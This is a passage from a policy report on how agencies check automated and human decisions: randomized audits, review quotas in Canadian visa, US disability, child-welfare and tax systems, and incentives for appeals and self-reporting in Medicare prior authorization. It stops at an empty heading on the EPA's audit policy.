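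The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses as a package, so its main results don't show which of them an agency should adopt. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because higher pay without checks would leave room for bribes, and checks would be a weak deterrent if auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. Other evidence from the second year suggests that the bonuses themselves helped. The findings about false reports cover only the plants that filed an audit, and roughly three in ten in each group did not. The later pollution survey also included plants that had not filed one.

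### When a random check changes behaviour

Both Gujarat experiments involved the same regulator in the same years, and some of the same plants. Random visits to factories accomplished little, while random checks on the factories' auditors changed both the reports and the pollution. A check on an auditor always tests a specific number the auditor reported, and any large mismatch counts against the auditor, however dirty the plant is. A random visit to a factory had much effect only if it happened to find an extreme polluter.

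The rate of checking also matters, because a rate high enough to measure errors across a whole agency may be far too low to worry any one applicant. Suppose an auditor files 15 reports a year, the most that Gujarat allows one team, and falsifies five. If each report has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one false report is checked is about 67%. If the board checked only 1% of reports, that chance would fall to about 5%. The food agency in the earlier calculation also reviews 1% of its decisions (1,000 of 100,000), so an importer who submitted five false applications could reasonably expect to get away with all of them.

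Inspection can also work when the standards are clear and a poor result has consequences. In *Randomized Regulation*, Bedoya, Das and Dolinger divided all 1,348 health facilities in three Kenyan counties into 273 local markets and randomly assigned the markets to a new inspection system or a control group. Inspectors visited the facilities and, depending on what they found, recommended closure or set a timetable for improvements. Compliance with patient safety standards rose. The experiment supports inspection, but it doesn't show whether targets should be chosen or drawn at random, because it compared the new system with the existing one.

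| Study | What chance decided | What could follow a bad finding | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' appeals (Ho and colleagues) | Which 5–10% of draft opinions attorneys reviewed | A memorandum to the judge who had signed the draft | No appreciable effect on appeals or remands |
| Factory inspections (Duflo and colleagues) | Which plants received extra visits | A citation, with heavy costs mostly for extreme polluters | Compliance only slightly better |
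| Factory auditors (Duflo and colleagues) | Which plants had independent auditors, and which readings the colleges repeated | Lower pay in the second year, and possibly loss of work | 80% fewer false reports; pollution down 0.21 standard deviations |
| Kenyan health facilities (Bedoya and colleagues) | Which local markets had the new inspections | A recommendation to close, or a timetable for improvement | Compliance rose |

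The third column explains more of the difference between the results than the second. In the two studies with weak effects, a typical bad finding had little consequence for anyone. This pattern is tentative because it rests on four studies in very different settings, but it suggests that an agency should decide what will follow from a bad finding before it decides how many files to select for review.

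Random review without consequences can still measure how often decisions are wrong, provided that the reviewers apply the right standard. Appeals are a poor substitute because, as Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) point out in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, people's circumstances affect whether they appeal. For example, whether an immigrant is in US government detention affects how likely they are to appeal a deportation order, however flawed the order is. Ho, Marcus and Ray wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The body's subsequent recommendation, of the same title, advises agencies to consider combining methods such as random sampling, targeted review and review by colleagues.

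### When local knowledge selects better

The Gujarat board selected plants better than chance because pollution was concentrated in a small number of them, staff had some idea which ones they were, and the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. Each of these conditions could fail elsewhere. If errors are spread evenly across an agency's decisions, staff can't target them. If staff rely on an old reputation, they will keep visiting a factory that cleaned up years ago.

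Random selection is also an easy benchmark to beat. An agency that already targets its reviews is more likely to be choosing between its staff's judgement and a risk score. Bachas, Brockmeyer, Ferreira and Sarr compared the two in Senegal, where tax inspectors selected part of the annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm selected the rest. The inspectors' choices uncovered far more unpaid tax. This is a reason not to assume that a score will beat experienced staff, especially where the tax office has little data and inspectors know things about local businesses that no database contains. The result might be different in a country with detailed digital records.

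Inspectors who choose their own targets can also spare a friend or harass a rival. A random draw prevents such favouritism, and a published scoring rule reduces it. An agency that lets staff choose most cases could therefore ask them to record their reasons in advance, and review a smaller random sample for comparison. If the staff's choices turn up errors no more often than the random sample does, their local knowledge is doing little to improve the selection.

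### From judges and factories to software

None of these experiments tested the review of automated decisions, so applying them to the food agency takes several assumptions.

The first is that somebody can respond to the threat of a check. Gujarat's auditors became more truthful because they had pay and future work to lose. Software has neither to lose, so a licensing program will make the same name-matching errors whether the agency reviews one file in five or none. Deterrence can affect only the people around the program, such as the supplier who maintains it, the staff who enter the data, and the firms that apply for licences.

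The experiment with auditors is therefore most relevant when a supervised firm owns the software. If a bank had to hire an outside auditor to certify its loan program, the auditor would face much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. A financial regulator could assign the auditor, pay from a common fund and have independent staff repeat a random share of the tests. The repeat tests are useful only if an honest auditor and an honest checker would get similar results. The checker needs the version of the program that the auditor examined, because an update between the two tests could cause a mismatch.

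A repeated error is easier to correct in software than across a board of 90 judges, which also favours random review. After an attorney persuaded one judge to fix a draft, the others could go on making the same mistake. But if a reviewer at the food agency finds one bad name match, the technical staff can correct the rule and search for every other refusal it produced, as they did for Marlow's director. One randomly selected case could then lead to many corrections, and the earlier estimate of $3,000 per correction would be much too high.

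That benefit depends on someone looking for the cause. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, three of the four most common errors in newer cases stayed the same from 2020 to 2022. The most common, at 31% of the total, was sending cases back unnecessarily to the office that had first decided them. GAO found that officials had some ideas about why judges did this but had not formally studied them.

Timing could also change the result. The Board's attorneys reviewed draft decisions before the veterans received them, whereas an automated refusal may reach the importer within seconds. To copy the Board's design, the food agency would have to hold the sampled decisions until someone had read them, which would delay some applicants at random.

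An agency may have the least local knowledge when it first introduces software. The Gujarat board had dealt with its plants for years, but staff with a new licensing program have little experience of where it goes wrong and may expect the mistakes that human officers used to make. Random review is more valuable in that period because it does not depend on anyone's guess. Once the agency has seen a few hundred errors, it can move more reviewers to the kinds of decisions where they occurred, and keep reviewing a random sample in case the next update causes new kinds of errors.

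## Records of systems that sample or use thresholds

Canada's immigration department, the US Social Security Administration, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania and the US Internal Revenue Service all select cases for review without waiting for an appeal, and each has left a different kind of record. The Canadian software approves part of an application by itself. In the three American systems, software mainly scores or selects cases, and people remain responsible for the decisions.

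### Visitor visas in Canada

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018. By January 2022 it had sorted more than a million applications, and that month it extended the sorting to all applications from outside Canada.

*Promoting Fairness in Canadian Immigration Decisions*, a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration, describes how software and officers process applications. Rules written by experienced officers first pick out complex applications, such as those from people with a criminal conviction, and send them to an officer. A second set of rules, which machine learning derived from thousands of past decisions, sorts the rest into three tiers. The software approves the eligibility of applicants in the simplest tier, and officers assess the other two. An officer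 then checks each approved applicant for security and criminality problems, makes the final decision, and may reconsider eligibility.

According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, none of the department's tools may refuse an application or recommend refusal. Any wrong eligibility finding by the software therefore favours the applicant, so IRCC has to look for these errors itself.

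Canada's immigration department (IRCC) sends some approved files back for a full human review. The parliamentary committee, relying on an internal document from about 2020, put the share at 10% of the simplest tier each day. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives it only as "a certain percentage". Neither account explains whether staff draw the files at random. For a work permit scheme for young people, IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* commits the department to drawing a random sample twice a week for full manual review.

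The published impact assessments reveal little about what these checks find. For two other work permit tools, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) confirms that officers can override the software and that the department logs each override. These are yes-or-no answers on a form, so they don't show how many overrides occurred. The department also monitors whether officers reach the same favourable findings as the tools, and claims that this ensures the tools have introduced no bias. Agreement can't ensure that, because IRCC staff wrote the tools' rules and could have built in the same mistaken assumptions that officers make.

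Agreement is also less informative if officers know what the software decided. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the visitor visa assessment states that officers will not know the rules or receive the system's analysis. But an officer who receives a file with eligibility already approved can presumably guess that the software approved it. The peer reviewers of the youth work permit model warned that officers who knew of an automatic approval might be less strict in later checks.

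Checking a sample of approvals cannot reveal routine applications that the software wrongly sent to the slower queue. Most applicants in that queue still get approval, but they wait longer. IRCC rated the visa system's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", partly because the system cannot refuse anyone. Das and colleagues contrast this rating with online posts about visa applications. One person reported a wait of 270 days, and another, who was pregnant, wanted her parents' help, but IRCC had refused them visas. The posts show how much can depend on a visa, but their writers could not tell whether software had affected their cases. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports the same difficulty.

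The rule against automatic refusals also does not guarantee that officers refuse applications carefully. Many officers use a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, which condenses each application for quick reading but makes no decisions. In 2021, officers refused 42% of the visitor visa applications they processed with it, compared with an average of 26%. The parliamentary committee cautioned that the average included applications made inside Canada, while officers used Chinook only for those from overseas.

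By February 2026 the three visa models were still in use. The expert review published with the visa system's assessment dates from 2018, before Canada's directive on automated decisions took effect, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that it does not cover everything the directive requires.

### Disability awards in the United States

State offices decide most initial claims for US federal disability benefits. By law, the Social Security Administration (SSA) must check at least half of the state offices' awards to adults before paying benefits, a process called pre-effectuation review. People decide the claims, but a predictive model chooses most of the files to check by estimating which awards are most likely to be wrong.

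The Social Security Administration's latest report to Congress, *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, covers the 2024 financial year. Federal staff reviewed 354,496 new awards, or 51.3% of the total, and 3,675 decisions to continue an existing benefit. They returned about 14,700 files (4.1%) to the state offices for correction. About 5,700 of these (1.6% of all files reviewed) changed from approval to refusal, and the agency expects about 3,200 refusals to stand after all appeals.

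The official accuracy figure depends on what counts as an error. SSA reports that reviewers found "no deficiency" in 98.3% of favourable decisions in its main insurance programme, but it also returned 4.4% of new awards in that programme as deficient. The 98.3% matches the share of reviewed decisions whose outcome did not change, so it does not count faults in files that still reached an acceptable result. It also does not describe all awards, because a model chose most of the reviewed files for their risk.

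Appeals undo almost half the reversals. SSA estimates that about 2,600 people whose approvals were reversed on review will eventually receive benefits anyway. Some of them may have supplied new evidence or become sicker, so the reviewers were not necessarily wrong in every case. But the 1.6% reversal rate overstates the share of decisions that the review permanently corrects.

The programme still saves an estimated $12 or so for each dollar spent. The reviews cost about $60 million and the resulting appeals another $14 million, while the estimated lifetime savings were $919 million. Each lasting refusal cost roughly $23,000 to obtain and saved about $291,000. Under the threshold rule in the worked calculation, a $168 review pays for itself if at least 0.06% of files lead to a lasting refusal, and the actual rate was 0.9%.

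That calculation counts only the government's money. It includes the administrative cost of appeals but not the hardship of a disabled person who waits for an appeal and wins. SSA points out that it also omits any improvement in state examiners' work that comes from knowing about the review.

The average return does not show whether 50% is the right quota. Reviewing the last few thousand files may save much less than reviewing the first few thousand, and in the separate programme for people with low incomes the return was only about $3 per dollar. To judge whether reviewing more would pay, SSA would need the error rate among the awards that its model did not select. It could estimate this rate from the separate random samples of awards and refusals that it draws to measure each state's accuracy. These samples also cover wrongly refused claims, which the review of awards cannot find.

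NTD's *Social Security Takes Full Control of Medical Disability Reviews to Speed Benefits* (March 2026) reported that SSA would take over from the states all medical reviews of people already receiving benefits. Decisions from these reviews made up only about 1% of the files checked in 2024, so the main work of checking new awards should continue.

### Allegheny County's screening score

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline staff must choose whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. It combines county records into a score from 1 to 20 that reflects how likely a child is to be in foster care within two years. The county receives about 15,000 reports a year.

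A score near the top of the range makes investigation the default, and only a supervisor may override it. This is a severity threshold, but the software does not measure the harm alleged in the call. The caller's account is therefore the main information that staff have and the software lacks. A child with a long file of earlier contacts can score high after a minor complaint, and a child unknown to the county can score low after a serious one.

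The Associated Press reported in April 2022 that staff had disagreed with the score about a third of the time, which shows that they were not simply approving every score. The figure covers scores of every level, so it is not the rate at which supervisors cancelled default investigations.

A technical fault allowed researchers to test whether the disagreements were sensible. For a time after the launch, it miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so staff unknowingly saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval, so they were not overriding at random.

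The study is unusually good evidence because the staff were doing their real jobs and did not know that anyone would compare their decisions with corrected scores. It also fits the laboratory finding that reviewers do better when they have independent information to check against. However, the staff may not have recognised that the scores were faulty. They could have ended up closer to the correct scores by relying on the call and the family's records.

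In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined four years of screening and interviewed the staff. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Staff described weighing the whole situation and allowing for things they thought the algorithm got wrong.

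County officials called the comparison hypothetical, because the tool never decides alone. They sent the researchers updated data, and a second analysis reached the same main result. A smaller gap does not prove the individual decisions were more accurate. The county learns much less about children whose cases it does not investigate, so nobody can fully check the decisions to leave a family alone.

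Those results describe the tool's early years. In late 2018 the county introduced a second version, which dropped a separate prediction of whether someone would report the family again. By default, the new version also screened out certain low-scoring reports about older children without an investigation. Overrides in the other direction, where staff send an investigator despite a low score, therefore became more important.

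A later study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan found that racial disparities narrowed after the county adopted the tool, which Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped design. This is compatible with Cheng's result, because the later study compares staff who had the tool with staff who did not, while Cheng's compares staff who had the tool with the tool alone. Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining complaints that Allegheny's tool, which the county was still using, might discriminate against parents with disabilities.

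### Tax audits and the random sample

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to choose many of the returns it audits. It also audits a small random sample for research, which lets it compare the software's choices with what it would have found in other returns.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods. They used two methods whose errors run in opposite directions, which gave them a lower and an upper limit for the difference in audit rates. The IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Most of the difference was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low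 incomes.

The records of ordinary audits revealed that gap, but they could not show whether Black claimants had underreported more tax, because the IRS had chosen whom to examine. Elzayn and colleagues answered that question with random audits, which show what examiners find in returns not selected for risk. They used these audits to train models that predicted underreported tax, then simulated different ways of choosing credit claimants to audit. Choosing the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led the IRS to audit Black claimants at a higher rate.

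The disparity came largely from the goal of the selection. In the simulations, it grew when the software selected returns to minimise audits that changed nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. An agency that minimises unchanged audits maximises its reversal rate. This favours small errors that are easy to prove over large ones that are harder to find, even though the goal seems efficient. Limits on the number of complex returns had a similar effect. Returns with business income often have more unpaid tax, but they take skilled examiners longer, so a shortage of staff time can influence who gets audited.

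The IRS conducts many audits of tax credit claims entirely by mail and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer does not reply. A changed return may therefore mean that the claim was wrong, or that the claimant had moved or could not find the documents. A program that learns from such results may come to select people who are unlikely to reply.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might be audited at a disproportionate rate. That September he announced that the agency would substantially cut postal audits of certain credits, including this one, and change the selection program. Staffing has since become a bigger constraint. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported in June 2025 that the agency had lost about a quarter of its workforce that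 year. To find out whether the changes worked, the IRS would have to continue the random audits and repeat the comparison on recent returns.

### Workload and accountability compared

| System | What triggers review | Who may change the result | Volume | Known rates | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian visitor visas | Selection from files the software approved; 10% a day in an older account | The visa officer | Over 1 million applications sorted from 2018 to January 2022 | No published override or error rate | In use, February 2026 |
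| US disability awards | Legal quota of half, filled mostly by a predictive model | The state office, after a federal reviewer returns the file | 358,171 reviews in 2024 | 4.1% returned; 1.6% changed; 0.9% still changed after appeals | In use; reviews of existing benefits moving to federal staff |
| Allegheny County | A high score makes investigation the default | The hotline supervisor | Roughly 15,000 reports a year | Staff disagreed with about a third of scores in the early years | In use in 2023, under federal scrutiny |
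| US tax audits | Software for many ordinary audits; chance for some research audits | The examiner, then appeal bodies | About 780,000 audits of 2014 returns; 4,000 research audits for 2021 | About half of random audits changed nothing, in the returns from 2006 to 2014 that Henderson and colleagues studied | Selection program under revision from 2023 |

SSA's system creates by far the most extra work for reviewers. They read about 113 files for each refusal that survives appeal, which is worthwhile only because a disability award can last for decades. If the food agency in the worked calculation copied the 50% quota, it would need 50 times its present capacity to prevent errors worth a few thousand dollars each. IRCC's check adds less work, with one repeated assessment for every ten automatic approvals, and the department has found that the software lets it assess the eligibility of simple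 files 87% faster.

Allegheny's threshold adds little reading for staff, who already handle every call, but it later takes up investigators' time and strains families who did nothing wrong. The IRS's research audits are the smallest programme here, covering about one return in 40,000, but they provided the evidence for changing how the agency selects a much larger number of audits.

SSA gives the fullest public account of its results. It must tell Congress every year how many decisions it checked and how many changed, so an outsider can find the weakness in its accuracy figure. At IRCC, an officer deciding a routine visa file may rely on an eligibility finding that a program made under rules the officer has never seen. The officer can then explain the security check but not the eligibility finding, although IRCC promises that officers "remain accountable for outcomes".

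Allegheny can name the supervisor who approved an override, which is useful, but supervisors have a reason to leave high scores alone even when they doubt them. A supervisor who cancels an investigation will have to explain why if the child is later hurt, while one who lets a needless investigation go ahead can point to the default. At the IRS, no single examiner could have noticed or answered for the racial gap, because it was visible only across hundreds of thousands of audits. The commissioner eventually answered for it, after outside researchers had worked with Treasury staff to measure it.

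### What a low override rate can mean

Suppose officers at two agencies each check 10,000 automated decisions and override 96, or about 1%. At the first agency, the software is wrong in 120 cases and officers catch 80% of the errors. At the second, it is wrong in 800 cases and officers catch 12%. Both agencies report the same override rate, although the first has left 24 errors in place and the second has left 704.

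If e is the software's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn, the override rate is e × c + (1 − e) × f. The override rate alone is not enough to work out e, c and f. Accurate software lowers the rate by reducing e, and passive reviewers lower it by reducing c. A high rate may come from bad software or from reviewers who overturn correct decisions.

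The most direct way to tell the two agencies apart is to re-examine decisions that the officers confirmed. An independent team that reviewed 500 of them at random would expect to find about one error at the first agency and about 36 at the second. The team should not know what the software or the first officer decided, and it should apply the standard that a court would. Planting errors, as is done to test baggage screeners, would be a cheaper way to measure c.

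Agencies can learn from records they already keep, such as override results and review times. If appeal bodies restore many of the original decisions, as they do in SSA's case, f may be too high. An officer who confirms 300 long files in an hour has not read them, even if the software is accurate. But a slower officer may read carefully and still defer to the software, so long review times don't prove that the reviews are good.

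Comparing officers' override rates also helps. If an agency assigns files at random and, over enough files, one officer overrides 4% of the software's decisions while another overrides 0.2%, the software does not explain the difference. The comparison does not show which officer is right, so someone has to reread a sample of files from both. If every officer overrides 0.2%, the software may be excellent, or the officers may share a habit of approving its decisions.

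IRCC could make its check more informative by hiding the automatic approval from the officers who repeat the assessment and mixing those files with ordinary ones. Frequent disagreement would then be a clear warning. Close agreement would suggest that routine mistakes are rare, but it would not rule out bias, because the software learned partly from past officers' decisions. To find errors that officers and the software share, IRCC would need other evidence, such as whether visitors complied with their visas, though it could observe compliance only for people it let in.

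Software faults also offer a test of whether reviewers notice errors, as they did in Allegheny. An agency that discovers its program has been producing wrong results for a month usually repairs it and corrects the affected cases. Before doing so, it could compare how often reviewers overrode the faulty results with how often they overrode sound ones. If the two rates are the same, the reviewers were not noticing the errors.

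## Records of escalation started by firms

The four agencies in the previous section chose which cases to check. When a firm starts the review, by appealing or by reporting a fault in its own software, the choice of cases depends on what the firm stands to gain or lose.

### When an appeal is worth its cost

A firm appeals only against decisions that hurt it, and only if its expected gain exceeds the cost of appealing. This condition is q × V > a, where q is the chance of winning, V is the value of winning and a is the cost of appealing.

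Suppose an appeal costs $250 in staff time. A clinic that is 80% sure of recovering a $200 payment won't appeal, because it can expect only $160. The same clinic will appeal over a $5,000 payment with a 10% chance of success, because it can expect $500. Officials who handle appeals will then see the weak claim for $5,000 but not the strong claim for $200. Individuals face a similar choice, as did the older Australians whose requests for review are discussed in the next section.

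US health care has an unusually large public record of decisions to escalate. Medicare is the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run the plans, supervised by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). The insurers require prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment, for many expensive services. If an insurer refuses, the patient or the provider (the clinic, hospital or supplier) can appeal. Some insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests, but the published figures do not separate automated decisions from human ones.

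### Few appeals, many reversals

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least partly.

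About 380,000 of the roughly 472,000 appeals, or four in five, ended in reversal, but those reversals made up only 9.3% of all refusals. Nobody reviewed the other 3.6 million refusals. If all of those were right, insurers wrongly refused about 9% of the requests they turned down, and if all of them were wrong, about 98%. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked documents, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse on the file it had.

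The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers reversed more than 80% of appeals in every year. If people had at first appealed only the clearest mistakes, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have fallen. It did not, which suggests that many refusals that nobody appealed would also be reversed on review, although the mix of patients and treatments may have changed over those years.

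Reversal rates also vary widely between insurers and services. The table includes traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires prior authorisation for far fewer services.

| Who refused, and what | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals at least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, Kaiser only, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% |
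| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, hospital outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% |

The rule about costs predicts the contrast between ambulances and equipment. Prior authorisation for ambulances covers repeated, scheduled trips, so one refusal can cost a company a series of payments, and it may appeal even when its case is weak. An equipment supplier with one item at stake may appeal only when nearly certain to win. Kaiser doesn't fit this pattern, since people rarely appeal its refusals and win only about half of those appeals. It generally runs its own hospitals, so its providers may settle disagreements before anyone files an appeal.

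Newer figures are harder to interpret. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals of non-urgent requests in 2025. The rate may not have fallen from the earlier 80.7%, because that figure also covered urgent requests and smaller insurers. Federal rules require insurers to publish the percentage of successful appeals but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

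If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this may lead the insurers to consider appeals more carefully. Medicaid insurers, who cover people with low incomes, and insurers on the federal marketplace for individual policies face no automatic outside review, and they reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed refusals, respectively. The three markets differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for the inspector general's explanation. But the food agency could also send every appeal it rejects to an outside reviewer, without waiting for the importer to write again.

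### Medicare's WISeR model

In January 2026 CMS began to require advance checks on 13 more services in traditional Medicare in six states, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

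A technology company handles the reviews in each state. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a provider submits a request with medical records, and the company uses software and clinicians to compare it with Medicare's coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. A clinician must review a request before the company refuses it, but the guide sets no such condition for approvals. In this respect WISeR resembles Canada's visitor visa system, where software may approve an applicant's eligibility but may not refuse it.

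A provider whose request fails can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician in the relevant specialty. To appeal formally, however, the provider must first perform the service and submit a claim, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. Medicare's ordinary contractor then denies the claim, and the provider can appeal that denial.

Having to treat the patient before appealing makes appeals much riskier. Suppose a treatment costs a clinic $600 to provide, Medicare would pay $1,000 for it, and an appeal costs $100. If the clinic could appeal before treating the patient, it would risk $100 to gain $400, so it would need a 25% chance of success to break even. If it has to treat the patient first, it risks $700 to recover $1,000, so it needs a 70% chance, assuming the patient doesn't pay. A small number of formal appeals under WISeR would therefore be poor evidence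 that the refusals were right.

Resubmissions are more informative because they require less of the provider. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% after a physician reviewed the initial refusals. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that were first refused, or 58%. Some of those providers had presumably added missing records. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for each state's appeal rates, approvals, refusals and delays.

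### What a refusal is worth to the reviewer

CMS reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. The companies in WISeR instead receive a share of the spending they avert, according to GAO's legal decision on the programme, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026). They earn nothing for an approval. For a refusal, CMS takes the average cost of the service in the region, subtracts an allowance for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway, and pays 25% of the rest, subject to a quality adjustment. If the average cost is $1,000 and the allowance is 10%, the company receives $225 before any quality adjustment.

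Critics object that this rewards companies for refusing care. CMS replies in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that a company loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal. The company also receives at most one payment per patient for a given service, and pays for every further review. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

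These safeguards make a contested mistake unprofitable, but a company earns as much from a wrong refusal that nobody contests as from a correct one. If providers get 58% of a company's doubtful refusals overturned, the company still earns an average of about $95 per doubtful refusal, minus the cost of repeat reviews. It earns nothing for approving the same request. The Medicare Advantage figures show how few refusals people may contest.

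The quality adjustment does little to offset the incentive to refuse care. Low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. A company with the largest reduction could recover the loss by making about 11% more refusals that qualify for payment. The main checks on this incentive therefore have to be audits and the threat of removal. The contracts' payment terms are not evidence that any company refused care to earn more. However, earlier Medicare audits by contractors on contingency fees are a precedent, and DLA Piper notes that they led to a large backlog of appeals.

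Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and the one in Washington state refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate could mean that the companies were too strict, that the services were wasteful, or that providers did not yet know which records to send. Delays were also long, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing decision letters and other problems. Several companies blamed the rushed start. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care.

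HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study in which Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after WISeR's launch. In the first six months, monthly visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and visits for the other services fell by 19.5%. The comparison makes it likely that WISeR caused the fall. Neprash said the study could not determine whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary. Part of the fall may also come from providers who never submitted a request and so had no refusal to appeal.

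How well the clinicians review refusals depends on how much attention they can give them. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' concern that busy clinicians will defer to the software. The laboratory evidence makes this plausible, but the clinicians can check the software's output against the patient's records, while the caseworkers misled by a chatbot had no such records.

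The company in Ohio, by contrast, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Providers complained about delays but had no reason to contest an approval, so only a check of approved requests would show how many did not meet Medicare's rules.

WISeR also reduces review for providers with good records. A provider becomes exempt if it makes at least ten requests in an assessment period and at least 90% are approved. The rules also allow a limit of 80%, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) shows that the company in Washington chose it. Exemption gives providers a reason to prepare their requests well and frees reviewers for other files. But the companies may ask an exempt provider for records on no more than ten claims a year. Even if ten claims were drawn at random and all were correct, the result would still be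 compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, by the worked calculation's formula for samples without errors.

Medicare's contractor formally denies the claim, but it follows the technology company's decision. GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme, which is due to run until the end of 2031.

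### When a firm gains by reporting itself

A firm that finds a fault in its own software can report it or stay silent. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows when reporting is better for the firm. Let p be the chance that the regulator detects the violation, s the full penalty and r the reduced penalty for firms that report. Silence costs p × s on average, so the firm reports when r ≤ p × s. With a 10% chance of detection and a full penalty of $1 million, the firm reports if the reduced penalty is at most $100,000.

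The discount doesn't have to encourage violations. A firm deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay $100,000 whether it later reports or stays silent, so the deterrent is the same. But the regulator no longer has to investigate firms that report, and a firm that dislikes risk will prefer paying a certain $100,000 to a small chance of paying $1 million.

The chance of detection limits how much the regulator can fine firms that report their own violations. If a loan program overcharges each customer by a few dollars, the regulator might have only a 2% chance of noticing, and a reduced fine above $20,000 would then deter the bank from reporting the error. Random audits of the bank's decisions could raise that chance, so an audit programme may lead even firms that it never audits to report themselves.

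Other costs often exceed the fine. Suppose a bank that reports must also repay its customers an amount k, while a silent bank repays them only if the regulator finds out. The condition becomes r + k ≤ p × (s + k), or r ≤ p × s − (1 − p) × k. With the original 10% chance and $1 million fine, repayments of $50,000 lower the highest workable fine for a bank that reports from $100,000 to $55,000. If repayments exceed about $111,000, even waiving that fine entirely is not enough, and the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection or the penalty for silence.

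The model also assumes that the firm knows about its violation. A bank that never tests its loan program has nothing to report, and it may prefer not to test if the rule punishes only known faults.

### The EPA's audit policy

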